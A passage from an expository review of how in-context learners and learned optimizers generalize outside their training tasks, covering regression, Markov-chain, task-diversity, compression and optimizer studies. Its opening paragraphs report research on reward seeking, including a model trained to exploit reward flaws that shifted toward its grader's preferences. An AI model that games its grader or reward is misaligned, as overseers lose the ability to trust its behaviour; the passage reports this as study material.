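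Training can make a trait more common even when the trait has no effect on reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small table of action probabilities trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with that quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The Price equation, which biologists use to predict changes in a trait's frequency from its covariance with reproductive success, closely matched these changes. A network that learns a useful procedure might therefore also pick up habits that were never rewarded.

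Evidence from language models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test in which they used synthetic documents to teach models that their grader and another authority had different preferences, then measured which preference the models followed. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards shifted toward the grader by 86 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for the unmodified model. Because that training was deliberate, the 86 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both tests compared models by the reinforcement learning they had undergone but did not isolate how varied the environments were,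 so they are only indirect evidence on the prediction about variety.

### Regression problems

Linear regression is convenient for studying learned procedures because a network's predictions can be compared with the exact predictions of textbook methods. In 2022 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that each contained examples of a new linear function. The networks' predictions closely matched those of known algorithms. Shallow networks behaved like gradient descent, and deeper ones more like ridge regression or least squares, which solve for the coefficients directly.

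Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 how a transformer could run gradient descent without changing its own weights. The idea is easiest to see in the simplified transformer that Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, analyse. It has one layer of linear attention, which combines the examples in the prompt according to their similarity to the new input. After $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and with weights that are irrelevant to the ideal solution set to zero, its prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

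$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, x_i^{\top} W x_q.$$

If a linear model's coefficients start at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on its squared error changes them to $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The model's prediction for $x_q$ is then the formula above with $W = \eta I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The attention layer therefore gives the same answer as a linear model that has taken one gradient step on the prompt. With inputs scaled as in Bai and Huang's model, the ideal step size for a very long prompt equals the number of input variables.

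One step of gradient descent is much less accurate than least squares when the prompt contains few examples. With ten input variables, 20 examples and no noise, the best single step leaves about 35 percent of the variance in the answers unexplained, whereas least squares recovers the coefficients exactly from ten examples. With 1,000 examples, the single step leaves only about 1 percent unexplained, so a researcher who tested only long prompts could easily mistake one method for the other.

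The simplified model also shows why success in training is weak evidence that a network has learned the general rule. Each training prompt gives one linear equation for the network's weights. With ten input variables there are 110 weights, so a network trained on fewer than 110 prompts can generally fit every training answer exactly without learning the rule.

Later evidence counted against the claim that full transformers carry out least squares. In 2025 Joshua Hill, Benjamin Eyre and Elliot Creager trained transformers on regression prompts and then changed the distribution of the prompts. The transformers' performance broke down, although least squares would have kept working. The networks may still have learned a procedure, but if so, it was fitted to the kinds of prompt they had trained on.

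### A threshold in the number of tasks

Allan Ravent­ós and colleagues addressed the choice between storing and solving directly in 2023. They trained transformers on noisy regression problems with eight coefficients and varied the number of coefficient vectors in the training set. Two ideal predictors served as standards. One knows the $M$ training vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt:

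$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_m w_m \, e^{-\sum_i (y_i - w_m^{\top} x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\sum_i (y_i - w_m^{\top} x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other standard is ridge regression, which is the best method when any coefficients are possible and follow a standard bell-shaped distribution:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y.$$

The matrix $X$ holds the prompt's inputs and $y$ holds its answers. With few training vectors, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new coefficients. Beyond a threshold of very roughly 16,000 vectors, they behaved like ridge regression and handled new coefficients well.

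This is hard to explain by supposing that the networks stored a solution near every possible problem, because 16,000 points in eight dimensions amount to a grid with only about 3.4 values for each coefficient. The first predictor would also have had a lower loss on the training tasks, so the networks had learned a solution that was better for new tasks and slightly worse for old ones.

### Four ways to predict a sequence

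The regression experiments left open how a network implements each solution and why it switches between them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, investigated this with Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. They randomly generated $K$ chains with ten states each, kept them fixed throughout training, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences from them. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so storing 1,000 chains requires storing 90,000 probabilities.

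The researchers compared the network with four Bayesian predictors. Two generalize, using only statistics from the current sequence. The other two memorize, using the sequence to identify one of the training chains and then forecasting from that chain's stored probabilities. Within each group, one predictor uses only the frequency of single states and the other uses the frequency of pairs of neighboring states.

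A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a network was trained on two chains with states A and B, one that switches state 90 percent of the time and one that switches 10 percent of the time. The network then receives a long sequence from a new chain, which moves from A to B with probability 0.6 and from B to A with probability 0.9. This chain spends 60 percent of its time in A. If the current state is A, the correct probability that the next state is B is 0.6.

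| Predictor | How it forecasts | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizes from single states | Uses the share of B in the sequence | 0.4 |
| Generalizes from pairs | Uses how often B has followed A | 0.6 |
| Memorizes, using single states | Cannot tell the stored chains apart, so averages them | 0.5 |
| Memorizes, using pairs | Identifies the chain that switches often | 0.9 |

Only the predictor that generalizes from pairs gets the new chain right. On a training chain, the memorizing predictor that uses pairs does better, because recognizing a known chain takes fewer observations than estimating an unknown one.

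Gibson and colleagues measured how far the network's forecasts were from each predictor's during training, on both training chains and new ones. Early on, the network generalized from single states almost regardless of the number of chains. When $K$ was below a first threshold, the network next began to memorize, at first using single states and then gradually using pairs. When $K$ was above that threshold, it instead switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs, and could then predict new chains optimally.

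When $K$ was only a little above the first threshold, the network lost this ability with more training. It memorized the training chains, so its training loss kept falling while it got worse on new chains. The general solution lasted roughly four times as long each time the distance between $K$ and a second, higher threshold halved. Above that second threshold, it appeared to last indefinitely.

The two thresholds have different causes. Gibson and colleagues attribute the first to a race between circuits. The general circuit takes the same training time to appear however many chains there are, so it can appear first once there are enough chains that memorizing them takes longer. The second threshold reflects the network's capacity. Above this threshold, the network seems unable to reliably store and retrieve any of the chains.

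To find the circuits, the researchers cut the connections between parts of the network one at a time, replacing each signal with its average, and measured how the forecasts changed. In the general solution, the first layer attends to the previous state. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them, a mechanism called an induction head. In the memorizing solution, the network builds a summary of the whole sequence, which later layers use to retrieve the stored probabilities. The same network can therefore learn either a general procedure or a store of solutions, and researchers can tell which by examining its circuits.

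### When more training removes the procedure

Researchers had already seen in-context learning fade during training. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on a labelling task that a network could solve either by using the examples in the prompt or by remembering the labels from training. The networks first learned to use the prompt, then gradually came to rely on remembered labels instead, while the training loss kept falling.

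Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, give a theory of when this should happen. In their model, each of $D$ topics has its own probabilities for the $V$ words of a vocabulary. A document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from a single topic, and training uses $N$ documents. The in-context predictor ignores the stored topics and counts words in the current document. After $t$ words, of which $n_a$ were the word $a$, its forecast for $a$ is

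$$\frac{n_a + 1}{t + V}.$$

With two words, this is the coin rule from earlier. The specialised predictor is the Bayesian mixture over the training topics.

The specialised predictor can identify its topic after a number of words that grows only with $\log D$. The in-context predictor has to estimate the topic's whole distribution, and its excess loss falls only as $(V-1)/2t$ nats per word. However, it works equally well on topics absent from training.

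The specialised solution takes much more data to learn. It involves $D(V-1)$ separate probabilities, and even a learner that uses its training documents perfectly has an average excess loss of about

$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2NT}.$$

The in-context rule is far simpler than the specialised solution because, apart from a final rescaling, it is a linear function of the word counts. It belongs to a family with $V^2$ parameters, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, regardless of the number of topics. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that family has 1,024 parameters, while the specialised solution has 15,872 to estimate. The theory therefore predicts that, with enough topics, the in-context rule will appear first, last longer the more topics there are, and then be replaced by the specialised solution.

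A one-layer transformer followed this course with the same numbers of topics and words, and with documents of 128 words. At first, its loss on both familiar and new topics fell toward that of the in-context predictor. With more training documents, its loss on familiar topics approached that of the specialised predictor, while its loss on new topics rose.

The formulas give a rough idea of where the change happens. Near the end of a document, the current text provides about 128 words of evidence about its topic. The training set provides about $NT/D$ words, which is the same amount if there is one training document per topic. With 5,120 documents, or ten per topic, the stored evidence is ten times as large, so a network that ignored it would discard most of the available evidence. If some topics were much more common than others, the same reasoning suggests that a network would store the common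 ones first and still need the general rule for the rest.

Cagnetta and Christensen also varied the number of topics, using a vocabulary of 64 words. With 32 topics, the transformer matched the specialised predictor on familiar topics, but on new ones it did worse than guessing every word with equal probability. With 8,192 topics, it followed the in-context predictor on both.

Their theory seems to conflict with the Markov-chain results, in which the general solution can last indefinitely. The theory assumes a network with enough capacity to hold every topic, which must eventually specialise given unlimited data and training time. Gibson and colleagues' network lacked that capacity. The results suggest that a larger model, or more training on the same set of tasks, can weaken a general procedure, while adding new tasks helps to preserve it. The experiments used networks with one or two layers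 and tasks of equal frequency, so they do not show at what point a large language model would shift from a general procedure to specialised solutions.

### Telling a procedure from a store

A memorizing network also runs a procedure. The specialised predictor updates by Bayes' rule as each word arrives, just as the in-context one does. The difference is that the specialised predictor can only attribute a document to a topic on its list.

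A good test of that range uses new tasks on which the candidate predictors give different forecasts, such as the Markov chain where one forecasts 0.6 and another 0.9. Even on familiar tasks, the speed of learning within a prompt helps distinguish stored solutions from a learned procedure. A network that recognizes a stored topic improves very quickly once it has seen enough words to identify the topic. A network that estimates the topic from scratch needs about twice as many words to halve its excess loss.

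A network that stores many closely spaced solutions is hard to distinguish from one that has learned a procedure. For example, a predictor that stored only the biases 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 would lose about one extra bit over 14,000 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.505, too little for any practical test of its forecasts on that coin to detect. But storage can imitate a procedure this way only on simple tasks. A task with ten such numbers would need about $10^{20}$ stored combinations, so a network that handles new combinations accurately must use a more compact method.

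Networks can also fall between the extremes. Cagnetta and Christensen cite 2025 work that describes trained models' behavior as a weighted blend of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. Looking inside a network can help distinguish memorizing from generalizing, as it did with the Markov chains, but a circuit's general layout may not be enough to tell them apart. Gibson and colleagues found that the type of circuit their network used for memorizing can also produce optimal forecasts for chains it has never encountered, given a suitable architecture.

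## How in-context learners fare on kinds of task they were not trained on

Handling new coefficients in a familiar regression problem is only a mild test of novelty for a network. Tasks can differ from training in at least four ways. The mix of familiar tasks may change, as when a network trained mostly on fair coins later receives mostly biased ones. Tasks may come from an untrained region of a familiar family, such as lines that slope down after training on lines that slope up. They may come from a new family, such as curves after training on straight lines. The input may also be longer than any in training. Researchers often call all of these "out of distribution", which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

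### Lines, waves and mixtures

Much of the sceptics' evidence came from an early experiment by Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023). In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, they trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on lists of inputs and answers, each list generated by a single function. In one test the functions were linear with 20 inputs. Half were dense, meaning that every input mattered, and half were sparse, meaning that only two did. After 16 examples, a transformer trained on both kinds did about as well on each as a transformer trained on that kind alone, so it could evidently work out which kind it faced with almost no loss of accuracy. But a transformer trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, and vice versa.

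The researchers then trained a transformer on straight lines and sinusoids (regular waves). It predicted either kind well, but its predictions became erratic on sums of a line and a sinusoid, unless one of the two dominated.

In a third test, Yadlowsky and colleagues drew the sinusoids' frequencies from a distribution with an average of 1, in which a frequency above 5 occurs about once in 44 million draws. Predictions remained good as frequencies became rarer, then worsened sharply. They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability built into transformers, which is close to Millidge's position. Researchers have since found more extrapolation than this and begun to explain when it happens.

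### Why shared structure permits extrapolation

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest explanation, by analysing the simplified one-layer transformer described earlier. A small version of the model has three inputs. In half of the training tasks the answer depends only on the first input, so $y = ax_1$, and in the other half only on the second, so $y = bx_2$, with a random coefficient for each task. No training task uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and none uses the third input.

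As before, the network averages the products $y\,x_j$ over the prompt. If the inputs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this average approaches the coefficient of $x_j$ as the prompt gets longer, for any linear function. The network then multiplies each average by a learned number $s_j$ and uses the result as its estimate of the coefficient. With $n$ examples per prompt and no noise in the answers, training loss is lowest when

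$$s_j = \frac{n\,v_j}{(n+1)\,v_j + \sum_k v_k},$$

where $v_j$ is the average squared coefficient of $x_j$ over the training tasks. With 20 examples per prompt, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 0.87 and $s_3$ is zero. The network shrinks the first two averages slightly because they are noisy, and it ignores the third input because that input never mattered.

The table gives the expected squared error on each test as a percentage of the variance in the answers. Always answering zero would score 100 percent.

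| Change from training | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone, 20 examples | 13% |
| Frequency | $x_2$ alone, after training in which only a tenth of tasks used it | 21% |
| Untrained region | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 13% |
| Untrained region | $x_3$ alone | 108% |
| New family | $x_1^2 - 1$ | 123% |
| Longer input | $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone, 1,000 examples | 1.9% |

Tasks that use both $x_1$ and $x_2$ had zero probability in training, yet the network does exactly as well on them as on its training tasks, because it estimates each coefficient separately. It fails completely on tasks that use $x_3$, although a person would find $y = x_3$ no stranger than $y = x_1$.

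An exact Bayesian mixture over the training tasks would do worse on the combination, because it allows the answer to depend on the first input or the second, but not both. Given many slightly noisy examples of $y = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, it would put nearly all its weight on the hypothesis that only the second input matters and predict $4x_2$, which leaves 36 percent of the variance unexplained however long the prompt. The one-layer network extrapolates because it is too simple to represent the fact that no training task used both inputs. As in the earlier regression experiments, the model generalizes more broadly because it falls short of the Bayesian ideal.

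Kwon and colleagues proved a general version for very long prompts. If training tasks come from several distinct sets of directions (combinations of inputs), the network succeeds on any task built from those directions, even one that had zero probability in training. On tasks at an angle $\theta$ to everything in training, the unexplained share is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 25 percent at 30 degrees and 100 percent at 90 degrees. For $y = 3x_1 + 4x_3$, it is 64 percent.

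A full transformer could in principle learn the either-or pattern and lose the ability to extrapolate. The researchers therefore trained a small GPT-2 model with 20 inputs on tasks from two separate five-dimensional sets. Given enough examples, the model's error fell nearly to zero on every mixture of the two sets that the researchers tested. On tasks outside both sets, its error settled at the level the theory predicts. The theory also fits the regression failure that Hill, Eyre and Creager reported, because their test tasks were at right angles to the training tasks.

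### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, had tested a similar question experimentally. Their tasks were linear functions of ten inputs, with coefficients that formed an arrow of length 1. Two tasks are identical if the angle between their arrows is 0 degrees, and always give opposite answers if it is 180. The researchers chose a central arrow and trained each transformer only on arrows within a set angle of it, which ranged across transformers from 15 degrees to the full 180. They then tested each transformer on tasks at every angle from the central arrow, with up to 50 examples per prompt.

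Transformers trained on arrows less than about 120 degrees from the central one did well inside the trained region and worse outside it. When the training range extended beyond about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite to the central one. With noisy answers, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

Exact Bayesian inference would again have failed. A predictor whose prior covers only arrows within 120 degrees can never converge on one at 175 degrees. The closest it can get is the nearest permitted arrow, 55 degrees away, which gives a squared error of about 0.85 out of a possible 4. The transformers trained beyond the threshold had low error at 175 degrees.

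This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a procedure broader than its training tasks, but the region missing from training was not large. In ten dimensions, 94 percent of all arrows lie within 120 degrees of any given one. In three dimensions only 75 percent do, yet the threshold was still about 120 degrees, so it does not seem to depend on the share of the space covered. The missing tasks also had close relatives in training. Once the trained region extends past 90 degrees, every arrow outside it is the opposite of one inside. A network that had learned to reverse its prediction whenever all the answers in the prompt change sign could therefore solve the missing tasks.

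The result also shows that Kwon and colleagues' condition isn't sufficient for success on prompts of ordinary length. Even the arrows within 15 degrees of the center span all ten dimensions, so the one-layer theory would predict success everywhere in the limit of very long prompts. In practice, a direction that contributes little to the training tasks gets a small multiplier, and a transformer can learn that the answer nearly always lies close to the center.

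Such specialization helps when there are only a few examples. Transformers trained on a narrow region beat ordinary least squares on tasks from that region, because training had already roughly located the answer. Transformers trained on a wide region did about as well as least squares, so they needed more examples than the specialized ones to learn the same tasks.

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, spread over regions of different sizes. Transformers needed both many tasks and a wide region to succeed outside it. With few tasks in a wide region, they did badly even inside it. The width at which models began to succeed outside the region, measured as an angle, was about the same for models with two, three and ten layers. They found similar transitions in a classification problem and in a small nonlinear problem, though the threshold in the nonlinear problem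 ranged from 60 to 135 degrees depending on how they drew the parameters.

### When familiar tasks change in frequency

Changes in how often tasks appear harm performance less than new directions do, as the small example suggests. When only a tenth of training tasks used $x_2$, the network's error was 21 percent on those tasks and 11 percent on the common ones. If the rare tasks became the only tasks, performance would get worse but not collapse.

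Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a similar one-layer network for any such mismatch. A simplified version of their measure divides the strength of each direction in the test by its strength in training and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{c_j^{\text{test}}}{c_j^{\text{train}}}.$$

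This number is large when a direction is weak in training but strong in the test. The exact measure also accounts for noise, prompt length and the number of training tasks, all of which limit how well a network can learn the training distribution. In experiments on a two-layer transformer with the usual nonlinear parts, the exact measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's error across test distributions, compared with 0.96 for the simple ratio and 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity.

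More variety in training did not always help, which complicates the advice to train on as wide a range as possible. When the test emphasized directions that were weak in training, adding distinct training tasks could increase the error, probably because the network learned more precisely which directions mattered little in training. When distinct tasks were scarce, training on a narrower distribution than the one in the test sometimes worked better, because the network could then learn a few important directions well.

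A change in frequency can be extreme if the new tasks lie far out in the tail of the training distribution. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied how many examples an ideal Bayesian predictor needs to identify such a task. After $T$ examples, the part of their limit on the error that depends on the prior is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

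where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density that the training distribution gives to the true task. For a bell curve, the logarithm grows roughly with the square of the distance from the center, so a task twice as far out needs about four times as many examples. For a distribution with heavy tails, such as Student's t, it grows only with the logarithm of the distance. If the density is zero, the error need not vanish at all. Li and Teng's much larger penalty for rare tasks has a different source, the imperfections of real networks.

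Azizian and Hasan tested this by training transformers on regression problems whose coefficients came from distributions with the same variance but different tails. Transformers trained with light tails did best on test tasks near the center, while those trained with heavy tails did best on tasks far from it. Heavy tails lost this advantage when there were few training tasks. In another experiment, on random processes whose past strongly affects their future, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error even without a shift between training and test tasks. The same cut made almost no difference on processes with weaker memory. A developer who wants robustness to distant tasks may therefore need many more training tasks.

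### Networks and exact Bayesian methods

Slower computation at decision time might do better than a network that fails outside its training range. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) compared the two directly. Its transformer received 20 related datasets, then a few examples of the task it had to predict. The datasets came from the same prior as the task, so a good learner could first infer the prior from them. In training, the average coefficient varied between −8 and 8.

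The main comparison was with MCMC given the same data and the correct form of statistical model. Within the trained range, the transformer's forecasts on linear regression were almost indistinguishable from those of MCMC. Outside it, the transformer did better than MCMC when it had few examples of the new task. MCMC assumed an average between −8 and 8, so its estimate could not exceed 8 even if the true average was, for example, 12. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the transformer extrapolated to the new priors.

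A second experiment varied how often the prior produced extreme coefficients by using Student's t-distributions, in which lower values of the parameter $\nu$ give heavier tails, and so more extremes. A transformer trained only with $\nu$ near 20 still did well when $\nu$ was about 2.7, but did badly at 1 and below, where extremes are so common that the distribution has no mean. It needed training on similarly heavy tails to do well there. When training included values of about 0.14, it came close to the best possible forecasts across the whole range.

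When MCMC's assumptions covered the same range as the transformer's training, it succeeded and failed in nearly the same cases as the transformer. This supports the claim that the transformer had learned something very like Bayesian updating. It also weakens the case for decision-time computation, because MCMC ran a long calculation on every new problem and still failed when its assumptions left out the relevant priors. Extra computation helps only if it covers hypotheses that training left out.

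A test on real climate data went less well. The task was to predict air temperature from place, time and elevation, with related datasets from the same area at other times. When training covered all of 2019, two related datasets improved the forecasts for both 2019 and 2020. The researchers then trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second.

| Related datasets | Error in the last two weeks of June | Error in July–December |
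|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Two | 0.006 | 1.254 |

Error is mean squared error in the study's scaled units. The related datasets, which were meant to help the network adapt, made its error about 200 times larger in the untrained season. The network had probably learned relationships between datasets that held in the first half of the year but not in the second. The June data, which the researchers used to choose among models, did not show this problem. A version that ignored the order of the related datasets had an error of only 0.057 with the same training data, so the architecture made a large difference.

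### New families

A model can appear to handle a new family of tasks when it is combining familiar parts. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on multiples of three fixed cosine waves, with only one wave in each prompt, and the models then predicted sums of the three waves well. Models in the earlier 2023 study failed on sums of lines and sinusoids. The results probably differ because Kwon and colleagues kept the frequencies fixed, so every task amounted to finding three coefficients. The sinusoids in the earlier study varied in frequency, and no short list of fixed waves covers them all. To fit a line plus a wave of unknown frequency, a network needs a method that neither training family required.

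Generalizing between kinds of data that share no obvious parts is a harder test. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these, and used them to compress a gigabyte of new data. The new data always came from a different source, so models trained on ImageNet photographs had to compress pictures of celebrities, and models trained on volunteers' voice recordings had to compress audiobooks.

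The table compares standard compressors with the best models trained on the relevant kind of data. Each figure is the compressed size, including the size of the model, as a share of the original size.

| Data | Transformer | Standard compressors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.487 | 0.538 (FLAC) |
| Images | 0.285 | 0.426 (PNG), 0.260 (JPEG-XL) |
| Text | 0.217 | 0.286 (LZMA2) |

The models handled new sources within a familiar kind of data, but they failed to beat the standard compressors on a kind absent from training. Their size is unlikely to be the main reason, because even the largest model, at 40 megabytes, added only about 0.04 to the compression ratio. Mixing kinds of data in training also failed to teach anything general. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and 82.5 gigabytes of another kind of data.

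For models of this size, these results clearly favor the sceptics. Chinchilla, the optimists' example, is thousands of times larger and did transfer to images and sound. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues suggest that small and very large models differ in kind in this respect, but the models were also trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

In image classification, it can be hard to exclude a family of tasks completely. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) used 30 image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. They left one domain out of training, then asked the transformer to sort images from it into five classes, given five labelled examples of each. They report that the transformer generalized to the excluded domains, sometimes better than a model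 trained on a single large dataset. But a separate network processed the images first, and it had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many animals and vehicles. The transformer may therefore have learned a general way to compare examples while relying on that network for some of the knowledge of what to compare.

### Longer inputs

None of these successes required the networks to handle longer inputs than in training. The clearest result on longer inputs is still that Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed, probably because their training never included the later positions.

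The one-layer network avoids that problem because it divides by the actual number of examples and does not represent their positions. Its error falls from 13 percent with 20 examples to 1.9 percent with 1,000, but a network trained on prompts of 1,000 examples would reach 0.3 percent. The difference comes from the multiplier of 0.87, which training fitted to the noise in averages over 20 examples. Averages in longer prompts are more accurate and need less shrinking, but the multiplier stays the same, so the error cannot fall below 1.7 percent.

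Better ways of representing position would therefore solve only part of the problem. A network also has to learn how its calculation should change with the number of examples, and it cannot learn that from prompts of a single length. The least-squares formula, by contrast, specifies the calculation for any number of examples.

### Learning by trial and error

Learners in the experiments so far were given examples, but an agent in a new environment has to collect its own. In-context reinforcement learning trains networks to do this, using their record of past actions and rewards to choose their next actions. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes agents trained on rewards from agents trained to imitate recorded behavior, much like the two routes in the bandit example.

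Algorithm distillation, a method from Laskin and colleagues, is the best-known example of imitation. It trains a transformer to continue recordings of another learning algorithm progressing from clumsy early attempts to skilled play. The transformer may also learn to improve, so that its performance on a new task rises as its record of attempts gets longer.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memory of the training tasks cannot explain such improvement when new tasks differ drastically from them, so the network must run some kind of learning process as it reads its record. That seems right, but the process need not be general. The one-layer regression network also runs a learning process, and its estimates improve with every example, but it will never learn that the third input matters.

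Results on held-out tasks have been mixed. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vintix II* that algorithm distillation generalized poorly to such tasks, even after researchers extended it to several domains. Polubarov and colleagues instead used the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer, which had worked well in simple environments. Like the Thompson samplers described earlier, it learns to predict the best action from its record. To scale it up, they used flow matching, a technique for training networks to produce samples from a complicated distribution. They trained one agent on hundreds of tasks from many domains and found clear gains on held-out tasks.

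Both methods produce a learned procedure, so the improvement shows that how far the procedure extends can depend on what the agent learns to imitate, as well as on how many tasks it trains on. This fits the optimists' hope that agents can approximate Bayesian updating in rich environments. It also gives some support to the view that novelty requires work at decision time, because the agent has to act in the new environment before it can do well there. In a regression problem, a network that misjudges a coefficient can improve its estimate with the next example, but an agent exploring a new environment may do damage while it is still finding out what the task requires. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have mostly overlooked this danger.

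## How learned optimizers fare on models and tasks they were not trained on

A learned optimizer gets more information about a new task than an in-context learner, which has only its input, because the optimizer trains a model on the task and receives a new gradient at every step. Some recent learned optimizers have worked on models far larger than any they were trained on, and on different kinds of data. They are the best evidence so far that a learned procedure can apply broadly, although people designed much of each one by hand.

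### From gradient to update

Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight $\theta$, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square,

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,$$

and then, leaving out two small corrections, takes the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

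Here $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is the momentum, or average recent gradient, and $\sqrt{v}$ is the gradient's typical size. If a weight's gradient is always 0.01, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 and the weight moves by the full $\eta$. If the gradient keeps flipping between 0.01 and −0.01, the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in $m$, and with the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, each move is only about 5 percent of $\eta$.

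A learned optimizer replaces the fraction with the output of a small network $f_\phi$. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, use a rule of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,N\big(f_\phi(g,\ \theta,\ m_{0.9},\ m_{0.99},\ m_{0.999},\ v,\ a)\big).$$

The three momentum terms average gradients over periods of different lengths, and $a$ stands for several statistics of the weight's row and column in its matrix. $N$ rescales the outputs so that their typical size across the matrix is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of eight units, and the optimizer applies it separately to every weight. Adam's fraction is one way to combine such inputs, and training can find others.

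### Training the optimizer

The values in $\phi$ come from an outer training loop. Researchers pick a small task, such as classifying handwritten digits, and use the current optimizer to train a new network on it for $T$ steps. They then adjust $\phi$ to reduce the network's average loss along the way:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L(\theta_t)\right].$$

Calculating how $\phi$ affected thousands of successive steps gives very noisy results. Moudgil and colleagues instead add small random changes to $\phi$, run each altered optimizer for 50 steps, and shift $\phi$ toward the changes that gave lower losses. The partly trained networks then continue into the next 50 steps. Running 100,000 rounds on eight tasks in parallel takes at least 40 million steps of ordinary training. The networks are so small that this took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

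This is the earlier amortization formula with whole training runs in place of situations, so it rewards good updates only on the tasks the researchers picked.

### From VeLO to Celo2

That limit showed in early work. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network as an optimizer, but the approach proved hard to scale. In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training an optimizer called VeLO on thousands of varied tasks, with runs of up to 200,000 steps. This took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million hours on one of Google's AI chips. VeLO set its own step sizes and beat Adam on a wide variety of problems. But Moudgil and colleagues report that it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters, and that learned optimizers in general still struggled with runs longer than those in their training.

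Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, cut the compute needed for training to 24 GPU-hours. They trained the update rule first, then froze it and trained a separate network to set the step size. They also created many variants of a few training tasks. In each run they chose a random number $\tau$, divided the starting weights of the network being optimized by $\tau$, and multiplied the weights by $\tau$ whenever that network used them. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but if $\tau$ is 1,000, its weights are 1,000 times smaller and its gradients 1,000 times larger. An optimizer that does well for every $\tau$ cannot depend on gradients having a particular size.

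Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on diverse tasks it was not trained on, but it did not work on very large ones. Moudgil and colleagues later attributed this to the learned step sizes, so in Celo2 they let the user set the step size and trained only the update rule. The training tasks used four sets of images, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and the runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps.

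They then used Celo2 to pretrain a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it was trained on. Training remained stable and reached a lower loss than with VeLO or AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. Celo2 also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in its own training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games it did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. These tests involved both new families of task and longer runs, the two changes that in-context learners handled worst.

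However, the researchers still had to tune the step size for each model. The best value was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002, 23 times smaller, for the one with 1.3 billion. They tried seven values per task, so some of the adaptation to a new model came from trial runs on that model rather than from the optimizer itself. AdamW needs similar tuning, so the comparison is fair.

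### Practice at the later stages of training

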